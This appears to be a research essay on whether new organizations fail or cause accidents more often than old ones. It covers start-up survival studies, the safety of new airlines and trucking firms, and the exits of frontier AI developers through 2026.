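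In the 1986 study of charities, registration and other signs of outside approval went with a lower death rate, while most internal changes had no relation to it. Here the measures of routines are more closely related to survival. But they are rather loose measures, since one of them, hiring a lawyer, is a one-time event.

*Paradise Lost?*, the study of American communes, suggests that outsiders can also recognize a type of organization. It found strong support for legitimation of a commune's design, meaning that even a new commune had an advantage if its type was familiar. Yang and Aldrich measured whether outsiders recognized a particular venture, not whether they were used to ventures of that kind.

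Money invested after the first year was also associated with a lower risk. The coefficient on its logarithm was −0.041, which means that ten times as much money lowers the hazard rate by about 9 percent. The paper reports that the first $1,000 lowers the hazard rate by 25 percent, but that figure compares $1,000 with almost no investment. Going from $1,000 to $5,000 adds only 5 percentage points.

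Very little of what founders started with seemed to matter. Each five years of experience in the same industry lowered the hazard rate by about 10 percent, but experience as a manager, earlier start-ups, help from friends and relatives, and having worked with a co-founder before made no significant difference. Money invested in the first year lowered the risk at first, but the effect disappeared once the model included money invested later.

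The paper overstates how much that early money lowered the failure rate before its effect disappeared. It reports reductions of 36 percent for $5,000 and 39 percent for $10,000, but the published coefficient of −0.036 implies 26 and 28 percent.

### Whether these activities caused survival

Yang and Aldrich conclude that survival depends more on what founders learn along the way than on what they begin with. A venture that lasts five years has more time to hire an accountant than one that lasts five months, so simply comparing ventures with and without accountants would overstate how much accountants help. Yang and Aldrich address this by using monthly records. They count a venture as having no accountant until the month it hires one, and they compare it with others of the same age.

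They also controlled for whether a venture was bringing in more money than it spent. Positive cash flow lowered the hazard rate by about 65 percent, but the later activities still mattered. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects profitable businesses being able to afford accountants.

It doesn't account for what founders know about the future. Suppose two women start catering businesses and neither has made a profit. One has just won a contract for forty weddings, so she hires an accountant, joins the trade association and invests another $3,000. The other has had no calls for a month and sees no point in paying anyone. The first business will probably last longer, and some of the contract's effect will look like an effect of hiring the accountant. Ownership agreements raise the same problem, since partners who are about to give up rarely bother to divide the shares.

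Commitment raises a similar problem. Ventures with an owner working at least 35 hours a week had a 25 percent lower hazard rate. Once the model includes the later activities, that reduction shrinks only to 20 percent and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (coefficient magnitude 0.224, standard error 0.115). According to the paper, this loss of significance shows that commitment works through those activities, but full-time founders may well survive for reasons unrelated to accountants and plans.

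The evidence that starting conditions matter little is also weaker than it looks, because this study's nonsignificant results are often too imprecise to show whether a factor matters. Early and later investment are strongly correlated (0.82), so their effects are hard to separate. Only 8 percent of ventures had founders who had worked together before, which is few cases for estimating the effect of that experience. The estimated effect of drawing all the owners from one household was larger in magnitude than that of an ownership agreement, but so imprecise that it could be zero.

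Starting size was one of the strongest influences on survival in Munich, while the effect of starting money faded in the American data. Much of this difference may arise because the Munich study counted time from registration and the American study counted it from the founder's first step toward starting the business. A Munich founder might already have rented a workshop and bought tools before registering. That spending would count as starting capital in the Munich study, but if it came more than a year after his first step, Yang and Aldrich would count it as later investment. Both studies could therefore be showing that businesses with more money behind them last longer.

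A trial that offered accounting or legal help to randomly chosen ventures would show whether that help makes them more likely to survive. Without one, I would read the table as a decent guide to which ventures will last, but not to what a struggling founder should do. The table is suggestive evidence for the learning model at best. Hiring a lawyer may improve performance, μ, but the study did not measure whether it did.

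### Thirty-five American cohorts

A test with far more businesses gave mixed results on the early peak. Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020), in *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years*, used US Census Bureau records on 21.7 million establishments. They followed each year's new establishments separately for five years, from 1977 to 2011.

They fitted nine curves to each of the 35 cohorts and ranked them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. In 22 cohorts the risk fell throughout the first five years. In the other 13 it rose at first and peaked within six months, although only 8 of these showed the peak under both methods of estimating survival.

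The log-logistic curve that researchers had used to describe the delayed peak had no support in 31 of the 35 cohorts compared with a more flexible version. That version has one more parameter, which separates the height of the curve from its shape. The Munich researchers had also needed an extra parameter.

These results favor the liability of newness as a description of most years. However, *New Venture Survival*, a review of the research, describes the theory as applying regardless of historical time, place and type of organization. That version is too broad if 13 cohorts in one country really did have an early peak. The theory of Le Mens and colleagues could explain the peak, since it predicts that establishments that open in a crowded or difficult year will do worse at first. Prieto and colleagues did not test whether the 13 cohorts opened in such years.

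The early peaks are uncertain because these records are also March-to-March counts, so what happened in the months between has to be estimated from the fitted curve. For the establishments of 1979, the best curve peaks at 3.6 months with one method of estimating survival and at under two months with the other. With cohorts of several hundred thousand establishments, a tiny mismatch in the yearly numbers can also determine which curve is chosen, even if it provides little evidence about the first few weeks. Prieto and colleagues suggest repeating the work with more frequent data.

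The March counts also understate an establishment's age. A "newborn" establishment may already have had employees for eleven months, and its founder may have been working on it for a year before that. A peak "within six months" could therefore fall well into the second year after the founder began work.

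## Whether new firms are less safe in aviation, trucking and other hazardous work (1978–2026)

The evidence on new organizations so far has been about survival. Organizations that fail more often do not necessarily have more accidents.

Airlines show the difference between failing as a business and being unsafe. In 1978 Congress ended federal control of American airline fares and routes, and new companies entered the industry. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of research on airline safety, describes 19 new jet airlines. Most had gone out of business by 1991, but only three had a fatal passenger accident on a domestic flight between 1979 and 1986. By contrast, American Airlines was already decades old in 1979, when one of its DC-10s crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people, and the airline still operates today.

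A fatal accident usually costs an airline surprisingly little. Rose cites Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman's study of 62 accidents with passengers on board, which found that the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the next trading day. A loss of that size will not close many dangerous airlines. A cohort's failure rate falls as its weak firms close, but its accident rate would fall similarly only if the dangerous firms were the ones closing.

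Comparisons of accident records also need to account for exposure, such as flights or miles driven. Between 1990 and 1994, new US airlines had more accidents per flight than established ones. But 87 percent of the new airlines had no accidents, compared with 66 percent of the established ones, because the new airlines flew so much less.

### New airlines from 1990 to 1994

In *Aviation Safety* (1996), the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared 79 airlines in their first five years of scheduled service with 203 older ones. The new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, and the older ones had 0.36.

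An accident in these records is an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. They range from a single broken bone to a crash that killed 132 people, and include the death of an airline employee who walked into a propeller.

Part of the gap arises because commuter airlines, which mostly fly small aircraft, made 86 percent of new airlines' departures but only 34 percent of established airlines' departures. Among established airlines, commuters have more accidents per departure than large airlines. A fairer comparison applies established airlines' accident rate for each type of airline to the number of departures made by new airlines of that type.

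| New airlines | Departures | Accidents | Accidents expected at the established rate | Incidents | Incidents expected at the established rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 295,637 | 4 | 0.9 | 34 | 15.2 |
| Commuter | 1,866,002 | 9 | 8.6 | 142 | 108.1 |
| All | 2,161,639 | 13 | 9.5 | 176 | 123.3 |

On this comparison, new airlines had 37 percent more accidents than expected, rather than the 67 percent more that the overall rates suggest. If they had been as safe as established airlines of the same type, they would still have had 13 or more accidents about one time in six by chance.

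The excess is almost entirely among the large airlines. New large airlines had four accidents where 0.9 would be expected. Chance alone would produce four or more a little over 1 percent of the time, but three airlines had all four. With so few cases, the true risk for new large airlines could be anywhere from slightly higher than for established ones to about eleven times as high.

Incidents are more useful than accidents because there are more of them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, defines incidents as less serious events that affect or could affect safety, such as an engine malfunction or a collapsed landing gear. New airlines had 43 percent more incidents than expected, though about half of the new airlines had none.

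The Department of Transportation objected that the new airlines had too few flights for a reliable comparison. GAO replied that it had counted every event, not a sample, but that doesn't fully answer the objection. A complete count shows what happened in those five years, but luck still affects whether a dangerous airline has an accident in any given year.

GAO also broke down the rates by year of operation.

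| Year of operation | New commuters: incidents per 100,000 departures | New large airlines: incidents per 100,000 departures | Number of incidents behind the large-airline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 7.8 | 9 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 33.7 | 5 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 5 |
| Established airlines | 5.8 | 5.1 | 1,721 |

New commuter airlines had about the same incident rate as established ones in their first year. Their rate was twice that of established ones in the third year and slightly lower than theirs by the fifth. This delayed peak resembles the one in business failures among the Munich founders, although it comes much later and concerns incidents rather than failures. The figures for large airlines are too erratic to show a pattern, since the fourth-year rate is based on five incidents.

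Different airlines contribute to different years of the commuter curve, because GAO looked at a five-year window rather than following one cohort. The curve therefore may not show individual airlines becoming more dangerous and then safer. An airline founded in 1986 enters the figures only in its fifth year, so the fifth-year group leaves out airlines founded in 1986 that had already closed. If the closed airlines were also the careless ones, the improvement after the third year comes partly from their absence. The low first-year rate might also reflect poor reporting, since a new airline has to learn to report incidents as well as avoid them.

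The gap is widest in FAA enforcement actions, which range from warning letters to revoking an airline's right to fly. The FAA began 64.3 actions per 100,000 departures against new large airlines and 7.8 against established ones, about an eightfold difference. But its inspectors also visited the new airlines more often, about once every 20 departures instead of once every 66. Per inspection, the new airlines faced about two and a half times as many actions. Ten of the 29 new large airlines accounted for nearly three-quarters of the actions, so the problem was often with particular companies rather than with new airlines in general.

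### Why studies of the 1980s found less of a difference

In 1989, Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler tested the same idea on an earlier period, using accidents from 1982 to 1985 to compare 25 airlines that had entered after deregulation with established airlines. According to Rose, accounting for whether an airline was an entrant did not significantly improve their statistical model of accident rates. They also found no significant difference between the two groups' scores in a national program of FAA inspections.

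Their result conflicts less with GAO's than it seems to. As McKenzie (1991) points out in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, the entrants in their study had a higher average accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. GAO did not test whether the higher rate it reported could be due to chance, and its overall accident gap would probably not have been statistically significant either once commuters and large airlines were separated.

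A study of this size can easily miss a real danger. If new large airlines had twice the accident rate of established ones, they would average 1.8 accidents in five years with the number of flights in GAO's data. The difference would be significant at the usual 5 percent level only if they had at least four accidents, which would happen about 11 percent of the time.

The two studies also define newness differently. GAO counted an airline as new for its first five years and treated former air taxi companies as established. Studies of deregulation often counted any airline that was new to scheduled interstate service. Some of them list World Airlines, which had previously flown charters, as an entrant. Pacific Southwest Airlines had been flying within California since 1948. Stinchcombe would have seen both as old organizations doing something partly new, with staff who knew one another and a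 working maintenance department.

William Evans compared 105 airlines from 1971 to 1987 and found that, other things being equal, entrants had less than half the accident rate of established airlines. He suggested that regulators may have watched newly certified airlines more closely. If so, the entrants' good record is partly due to that scrutiny and does not show how safe new airlines would be without it.

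The results for fatal accidents are very different. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins, in *Airline Safety*, found that recent entrants had twelve times the death risk per flight of the large established airlines between 1979 and 1986. Rose puts the risk at about 1 in 870,000 flights for the 19 entrants and 1 in 11.8 million for a wider group of established airlines. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn also found a higher rate of fatal accidents among entrants, 0.90 per million departures compared with 0.22, but no significant difference on five of their six safety measures.

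McKenzie objects that the result for the 19 entrants rests on only three fatal accidents. This is a good reason to distrust the twelvefold estimate, because with so few accidents the true risk could be anywhere from about a fifth of the estimate to nearly three times it. Even a fifth would be more than twice the established airlines' risk, so the small count casts much more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. But the choice of which airlines to count as entrants matters a great deal, since one accident more or less changes the rate by a third.

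Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to rely on total accidents or fatal accidents. Rose (1990) argues in *Profitability and Product Quality* that fatal and nonfatal accidents probably come from the same underlying process and differ mainly in how they turn out. On that view, the total is the better measure because it includes more accidents, and the entrants' extra fatal accidents may be bad luck. But if airlines can hardly prevent most minor accidents, such as a passenger breaking an ankle in turbulence, counting them will hide a real difference in serious accidents.

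### Truck crashes and the age of the company

Trucking has many more companies and many more crashes than aviation. Congress loosened controls on entry to the industry in 1980. *Deregulation, New Entrants, and the Safety Learning Curve* (Corsi and Fanara, 1988) compared trucking companies by when the federal government first certified them, using government safety reviews conducted between September 1986 and April 1988.

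| | Certified before July 1980 | July 1980 to 1984 | 1985 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Had an effective system to control drivers' hours (%) | 37.0 | 35.0 | 16.8 |
| Complied with vehicle inspection procedures (%) | 40.7 | 46.8 | 29.3 |
| Had a driver safety training program (%) | 33.7 | 32.0 | 17.4 |

The newest carriers, with up to about three years of experience, crashed 47 percent more often per mile than the oldest. They were also about half as likely to have a system for controlling drivers' hours to prevent fatigue. Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara called this a safety learning curve. The middle group did about as well as the oldest on all three procedures, so if carriers were learning, they did most of it in the first few years.

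The table compares new carriers with different, older ones, so the worst new carriers may have closed before they got old. It also doesn't separate the effect of age from that of size.

Federal researchers then made three attempts to repeat the result, described in *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000) from the Volpe Center, a federal transportation research institute. The first, in 1995, found 0.505 crashes per million miles among carriers registered for a year or less, falling to 0.411 among those registered for more than ten years. But it found no relation between a carrier's age and its ratings for complying with safety rules.

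The researchers later found two mistakes in the crash figures. They had counted only crashes that the carrier could have prevented, unlike Corsi and Fanara, and the official definition of a crash had changed halfway through the period. In 1998 they tried again with consistent definitions, measuring crashes per mile in one analysis and per truck in another. The crash rate did not fall steadily with age in either analysis, although the most experienced carriers usually had the lowest rate.

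This time, compliance improved with age. Carriers in their first year had 128.8 serious safety-management violations per 1,000 drivers, compared with 3.3 among carriers more than eight years old. Company size probably explains part of the gap. If inspectors count a missing drug-testing program once per company, a firm with three drivers has 333 violations per 1,000 drivers and a firm with 300 drivers has 3.3. A second set of violations, more directly about drivers, still fell from 9.8 to 2.1 per 1,000 drivers.

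Some of the disagreement over crashes may come from errors in carriers' recorded ages. The researchers measured a carrier's age from the date its registration form reached a federal database. When they surveyed carriers, they found that many companies hauling their own goods had registered late. A furniture maker with a few large trucks, for example, may not think of itself as a motor carrier. If it registered after ten years of running trucks, the study would count it as new, and its experience would make new carriers look safer than they are.

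The third attempt, in 2000, found a much wider gap in crashes. It used a federal scoring system that ranks carriers against one another and flags those in the worst quarter as deficient. Among carriers registered for less than two years, 47.7 percent had a deficient accident score, compared with 23.7 percent of the others.

That gap may be exaggerated because a carrier gets a score only after accumulating enough data, and most new carriers haven't. A new firm with two crashes in its first year is more likely to receive a score than one that drove carefully and was never inspected. The Volpe Center concluded from these studies that both crashes and compliance follow a learning curve, but the evidence is reasonably good for compliance and mixed for crashes.

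### The federal program for new truckers

Until the early 2000s, a trucking company could start operating between states once it had registered and bought insurance. Nobody had to check first whether it knew the safety rules. The 1999 Motor Carrier Safety Improvement Act led to what is now called the New Entrant Safety Assurance Program.

According to the trade magazine Bulk Transporter, the rule as first issued required applicants to show that they knew the safety regulations and to certify that they would follow them. The regulations include rules on drivers' qualifications, working hours, drug and alcohol testing, and vehicle condition. The company could then start operating, and an official would visit within 18 months to audit its safety management. If it lacked basic controls, it could not get permanent authority to operate. In 2012 Congress shortened the audit deadline to 12 months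 for trucking companies and 120 days for bus companies.

The program therefore puts new companies on probation rather than testing them before entry. A company with no system for controlling drivers' hours can promise to have one and then run trucks for most of a year before anyone checks. If Corsi and Fanara were right that companies do most of their learning in the first few years, an audit at the end of the first year comes after some of the most dangerous driving.

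Cantor, Corsi and Grimm (2017), in *The impact of new entrants and the new entrant program*, found that carriers that had entered before the program had significantly better safety records than new entrants. The earlier carriers were also older and would probably have had better records anyway, so this finding does not mean that the program failed. To find out whether the program's audits prevent crashes, researchers would need to compare carriers of the same age, such as two-year-old companies just before and just after the program began. A better test would be to randomly assign new carriers to an audit in either their first or twelfth month and compare the two groups' crashes in between.

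The number of companies to audit has grown. FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers* reports that new registrations averaged 17,000 a month in 2021, twice the 2019 figure, and that single-truck companies accounted for most of the increase. Preliminary federal data also showed crashes rising among companies that had entered since 2018. The rise is worrying, but it does not show that newcomers crashed more than older companies on the same roads in the same years. *An Exploratory Investigation of New Entrant Motor Carriers' Longitudinal Safety Performance* (Miller and Saldanha, 2018) noted that the safety of new carriers had received limited attention.

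### Untried routines

If new firms are less safe, it could be because their routines are untried, their staff are inexperienced or they are short of money. A company can have all three problems at once, but each has a different remedy, and some of the evidence helps to tell them apart.

The trucking results fit the explanation based on routines fairly well. A new carrier's most obvious weaknesses are in its systems for controlling working hours, training drivers and inspecting vehicles. These routines take time to set up, and even a company with enough money can lack them.

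Foreign carriers that had just registered in the United States were usually experienced at home. In 2000, 50.3 percent of newly registered Canadian carriers had deficient results in roadside inspections of their drivers, compared with 35.0 percent of longer-registered Canadian carriers. For American carriers, the figures were 52.6 and 24.3 percent. The gap was about half as large for the Canadians, which suggests that some of the American newcomers' poor results came from unfamiliarity with federal rules and the rest from being new to trucking. The comparison is rough, since a Canadian company that rarely crosses the border may differ from one that does so every day.

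FAA officials suspected that new airlines had expanded their fleets faster than they could train staff and organize maintenance. ValuJet, a discount airline, is an extreme case. It began in October 1993 with 2 aircraft and had 47 about two years later. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, about four-fifths of the planes had been there for less than a year, as had about four-fifths of the staff if their numbers grew in proportion. A company like that is newer than its age suggests, because most of its people are still learning their jobs and hardly know one another.

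Through 1994, the FAA inspected ValuJet about a third as often as other new large airlines, even though ValuJet's incident rate was 40 percent above their average. FAA inspectors found 35 violations at the airline in October 1994 and 58 in September 1995. It had flown one aircraft more than 140 times with a leaking hydraulic line. On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet plane crashed and killed all 110 people on board.

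Small companies can also borrow routines from larger ones. Rose reports that commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny, a large established airline, matched the safety record of the jet airlines from 1970 to 1980, although commuter airlines in general had far more accidents. This suggests that small airlines do not have to be dangerous, though Allegheny may have chosen partners that were already careful.

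Stricter rules seem to have had a similar effect. In 1978 the FAA raised its requirements for commuter airlines' pilots, training and maintenance. The passenger death rate from 1979 to 1985 was less than half the rate from 1970 to 1978, and most of the improvement came from fewer accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather.

Nuclear power shows why researchers should also distinguish a new plant from a new organization. The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had been in commercial operation for about three months when its core partly melted in March 1979, but its operator had run the reactor next door since 1974. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 were about 35 to 40 years old. Neither company was new, and two accidents cannot establish how risk changes with a plant's age.

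### Inexperienced staff

Oster and Zorn attributed each airline accident to whatever began the chain of events. Pilot error began 0.60 accidents per million departures among entrants, compared with 0.16 among the large established airlines. Entrants' pilots may have had fewer flying hours, or they may have been experienced pilots who had just been promoted to captain or had trained on another airline's procedures. The accident counts do not separate the first explanation, which concerns staff, from the last, which is closer to a problem of routines.

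Workplace injury statistics have a similar limitation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes injury rates by industry and workplace size, and records how long seriously injured workers had been with their employer, but neither shows whether the employer was new. A roofer in his first week may work for a company founded last month or in 1950. To find out whether being new to the job or working for a new company makes him more likely to fall, researchers would need his start date, the company's founding date and hours worked.

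Rose's review also reports that airlines with more experience overall, measured in miles flown, had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents. The effect on total accidents was weak, and it disappeared once the model accounted for each airline's average accident rate.

These estimates are of little use for judging an airline's first few years. McKenzie cites an earlier estimate by Rose that each additional billion miles reduces the accident rate by 14.1 percent. GAO's 29 new large airlines together flew only about 150 million miles in five years, assuming 500 miles per flight. By Rose's estimate, a single airline that had flown all those miles would have cut its accident rate by about 2 percent. Airlines could learn much faster at the beginning, but a model that assumes the same percentage reduction for every billion miles cannot show it.

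### Shortage of money

An airline that is losing money can save some by postponing maintenance or shortening training, and passengers are unlikely to notice. Rose's 1990 study tested whether this happens, using 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. The model for the expected number of accidents at an airline in a given year is

E(*n*) = *D* · exp(*Xβ*),

where *D* is the number of departures in thousands and *X* stands for the airline's characteristics. These include its operating margin in the previous year (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue), its past experience, the average length of its flights, and how many of them were international. The coefficients *β* determine how much each characteristic raises or lowers the accident rate.

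A profit margin 5 percentage points higher, such as 10 percent instead of 5, was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents and more than 15 percent fewer fatal accidents the following year. The same difference was associated with about 20 percent fewer incidents at the smallest airlines in the study and 10 to 12 percent fewer at medium-sized ones. Among the very largest airlines, the more profitable ones reported more incidents.

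Using the previous year's profits matters because accidents are expensive, so profits and accidents in the same year would be related even if money had no effect on safety. Bad management could still explain the link, by causing losses one year and an accident the next. An earlier study found no significant link, but it covered only 11 large airlines over a few years. Evans found an effect similar to Rose's for total accidents in a sample of nearly 100 airlines.

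New airlines in GAO's data had 37 percent more accidents and 43 percent more incidents than expected for their type. By these estimates, profits alone could explain the extra accidents only if new airlines' margins were about 31 percentage points lower than those of established airlines. A gap of about 8 points would explain the extra incidents, using the estimate for the smallest airlines. Many struggling new airlines could be 8 points behind, but 31 points is a lot even for a bad year. This is only a rough guide because it applies estimates from one period to airlines in another, but it suggests that a shortage of money could explain many of the extra incidents more easily than the extra accidents.

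Other evidence also suggests that a shortage of money is not the whole explanation. ValuJet was profitable before its crash. Kanafani and Keeler found that entrants seemed, if anything, to spend more of their resources on maintenance than large established airlines did. In the 2000 trucking data, 55.2 percent of new carriers were deficient on driver safety, compared with 26.1 percent of experienced ones. The gap was much smaller for vehicle condition, on which 34.1 percent of new carriers and 27.1 percent of experienced ones were deficient. One would expect a company short of money to put off vehicle repairs, such as replacing worn brakes and bald tires.

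*Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates* (1992), a dissertation on American trucking from 1975 to 1986, argues that financially weak firms cut costs in ways that threaten safety, but that union contracts can limit what managers can change. A new company without a union, an experienced safety manager or frequent inspections has fewer people who can object when someone decides to postpone brake repairs.

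## How new frontier AI developers have survived (2010–2026)

GAO compared 79 new airlines with 203 older ones. Far fewer companies have set out to train frontier AI models, and most of those still independent are under four years old. The evidence here shows which companies kept going and which gave up their independence, but not whether any of them caused harm.

### Fourteen companies

Each company in the table started in 2010 or later as a separate organization, set out to train its own general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, and either released such a model or raised at least $1 billion to build one. The table covers fourteen of the best-known cases. Others, such as Cohere in Canada and MiniMax in China, would also qualify.

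For companies without an exit, the status column gives the date of the latest evidence that they were independent. The last column shows the number of years from founding to that date or to the exit. Some founding months are approximate.

| Company | Founded | Capital raised | Exit, or latest known status | Years observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | September 2010 | Over $50 million | Google bought it, January 2014 | 3.3 |
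| OpenAI | December 2015 | $137 billion in 2026 alone | Independent, November 2026 | 10.9 |
| Z.ai | June 2019 | Over $0.5 billion from its 2026 share listing alone | Independent and listed in Hong Kong, October 2026 | 7.3 |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | At least $220 billion | Independent and listed in New York, November 2026 | 5.8 |
| Character.AI | November 2021 | About $0.2 billion | Google hired its founders, August 2024 | 2.8 |
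| Adept | Early 2022 | About $0.4 billion | Amazon hired its leaders, June 2024 | 2.4 |
| Inflection | March 2022 | About $1.5 billion | Microsoft hired most of its staff, March 2024 | 2.0 |
| xAI | March 2023 | At least $20 billion | Merged into SpaceX, February 2026 | 2.9 |
| Moonshot | Early 2023 | Total not public | Independent, October 2026 | 3.6 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | About €2.8 billion | Independent, September 2025 | 2.4 |
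| DeepSeek | July 2023 | About $22 billion from outsiders | Independent, October 2026 | 3.3 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $7–8 billion | Independent, August 2026 | 2.2 |
| Reflection | 2024 | At least $2 billion | Independent, October 2026 | 2.3 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion | Independent, November 2026 | 1.8 |

The largest totals combine several reports. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. It then sold 956 million new shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (Anthropic, 2026), for another $79.4 billion before fees. OpenAI's total combines $122 billion from March 2026 with a later $15 billion round reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

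DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised over 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Until then it had relied on High-Flyer, the hedge fund that started it. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* describes a second round as nearly complete in October. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* gives Moonshot's valuation as about $50 billion but doesn't give the total it has raised.

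### What counts as an exit

None of the fourteen closed outright while it was still training frontier models. If only bankruptcy or closure counts as failure, none has failed.

Two of them lost their independence. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for several hundred million dollars. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI, which he also controlled, in a share deal that NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* (2026) values at about $250 billion. Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) dates the name change to July. Los Angeles Times' *Behind Elon Musk's plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) lists AI alongside rockets and satellite internet among SpaceX's business lines. Both acquisitions are exits, but it would be odd to call either a business failure.

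In 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and paid to license its models, without buying the company. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI, respectively. All three start-ups remained legal entities but retreated from training frontier models. Inflection turned to business software and Adept to tools that carry out office tasks, while Character.AI kept its chatbot app and relied more on other companies' models.

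A company register would list all three as active. In the West German records, a business could disappear while its staff kept working together under another number. Inflection was the reverse, because the company survived but its staff had moved. Character.AI is harder to classify. It stopped being a frontier developer but did not fail as a business, since most of its employees stayed and millions of people kept using the app.

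Losing staff does not by itself count as an exit. By November 2026 a third of Thinking Machines' team had left, some for Meta, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). But the company had released its own model, Inkling, in July and was preparing to raise another $5 billion.

### Exits per company-year

Two developers, DeepMind and xAI, exited through a purchase or merger. The total rises to five if exits also include deals in which a larger company hires a start-up's leading staff and the start-up retreats from frontier training.

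The fourteen companies add up to 53 company-years, where one company observed for one year is one company-year. The yearly exit rates are

narrow: 2 / 53 = 3.8 percent

broad: 5 / 53 = 9.4 percent.

Both calculations include a start-up only until its staff deal, because what remains of it no longer trains frontier models. They include Mistral only until September 2025, because the table has no later evidence about it.

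With so few exits, the true exit rates could be very different from the observed ones. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent for the narrow definition and from 3 to 22 percent for the broad one. The March 2013 cohort of American establishments closed at a rate of 20.4 percent in its first year and 7.7 percent in its tenth, and both figures fall within the broad definition's interval. The data therefore cannot show whether a frontier developer is more likely to disappear than an ordinary business.

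Splitting the years by age produces a striking pattern.

| Age of company | Company-years | Narrow exits | Broad exits | Broad exit rate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 27.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 years | 13.2 | 2 | 5 | 38 |
| Over 4 years | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the five exits came in a company's first two years. This looks like a liability of adolescence, and it is hard to attribute to chance. If the exits fell at random across the 53 company-years, all five would come after the first two years only about one time in 40.

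But the exits were not independent. Microsoft, Amazon and Google made their three staff deals within five months in 2024, when all of them wanted people who could build large models. If those deals count as one event, the first two years would have no exits by chance alone about one time in nine.

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had also started within about five months of one another. Their exits could mean that companies are especially at risk in their third year, or that 2024 was a dangerous year for companies of any age. As with the mining businesses in 2015, telling these explanations apart would require data on many more companies, founded in different years.

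The zero in the bottom row is even weaker evidence, because only OpenAI, Z.ai and Anthropic have passed the age of four, and OpenAI accounts for 6.9 of the 12 company-years. One exit among the three would have raised the rate to about 8 percent.

### Companies that never became known

The top row almost inevitably leaves out the earliest failures, because every company in the table had to last long enough to release a model or raise a very large sum. This is another case of left truncation. If a researcher left Google in 2022 to train a large model, failed to raise money and gave up after eight months, nobody would put her company on a list of frontier developers.

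DeepSeek, for example, drew little public attention until January 2025, when it was about eighteen months old. If it had closed after a year, it would probably be missing from the table. Leaving out every company's first year roughly corrects for this. It removes 14 company-years and no exits, which raises the broad exit rate from 9.4 to 12.8 percent.

Fame also affects which later exits people notice. A deal with Google or Microsoft makes headlines, but a gradual retreat from training large models may not. The German company Aleph Alpha moved away from competing on large models in 2024, more than five years after its founding. The Chinese company 01.AI gave up training the largest models in early 2025, before it was two years old. Counting both retreats as broad exits would add one to each of the rows that now show zero and make the apparent pattern of adolescence much less clear.

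### When the first money runs out

Even without a reliable age pattern, the exit dates allow a rough test of the endowment argument. It implies that a very large first funding round should delay the period when a developer is most likely to fail until the money is nearly gone.

Frontier developers have unusually large endowments. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first round, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*. Reflection raised $2 billion in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*, and did not unveil its first large model, Beam, until October 2026. Safe Superintelligence had a little over 50 employees and no product in August 2026. It had raised $7 billion according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, though the rounds listed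 in Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* add up to $8 billion.

A new company's endowment also includes goodwill. Investors were ready to value Thinking Machines at $40 billion, more than three times its first valuation, even after it had lost a third of its team. But a company's goodwill can run out before its money does. Globes reports that some of Safe Superintelligence's backers are thought to be pressing for progress towards a product, which is roughly how the honeymoon period described by Fichman and Levinthal would end.

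For four of the five exits, the timing of the last large funding round is known.

| Company | Last large round | Exit | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $1.3 billion, June 2023 | March 2024 | 9 |
| Adept | $350 million, March 2023 | June 2024 | 15 |
| Character.AI | $150 million, March 2023 | August 2024 | 17 |
| xAI | $20 billion, early 2026 | February 2026 | About 1 |

Adept fits the argument best. It said at the time that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its models. Character.AI had also gone well over a year without another large round. Inflection fits less well, because it made its deal only nine months after raising $1.3 billion. It may already have committed much of that money to chips, but outsiders can't tell how much was left without published accounts.

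xAI does not fit. The Saudi company Humain put in $3 billion in the same month as the merger, as part of the $20 billion round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). xAI may have expected to need far more than it had raised, but its first capital had not simply run out. DeepMind does not help much either way, since it sold itself after raising little money and before training a model cost billions.

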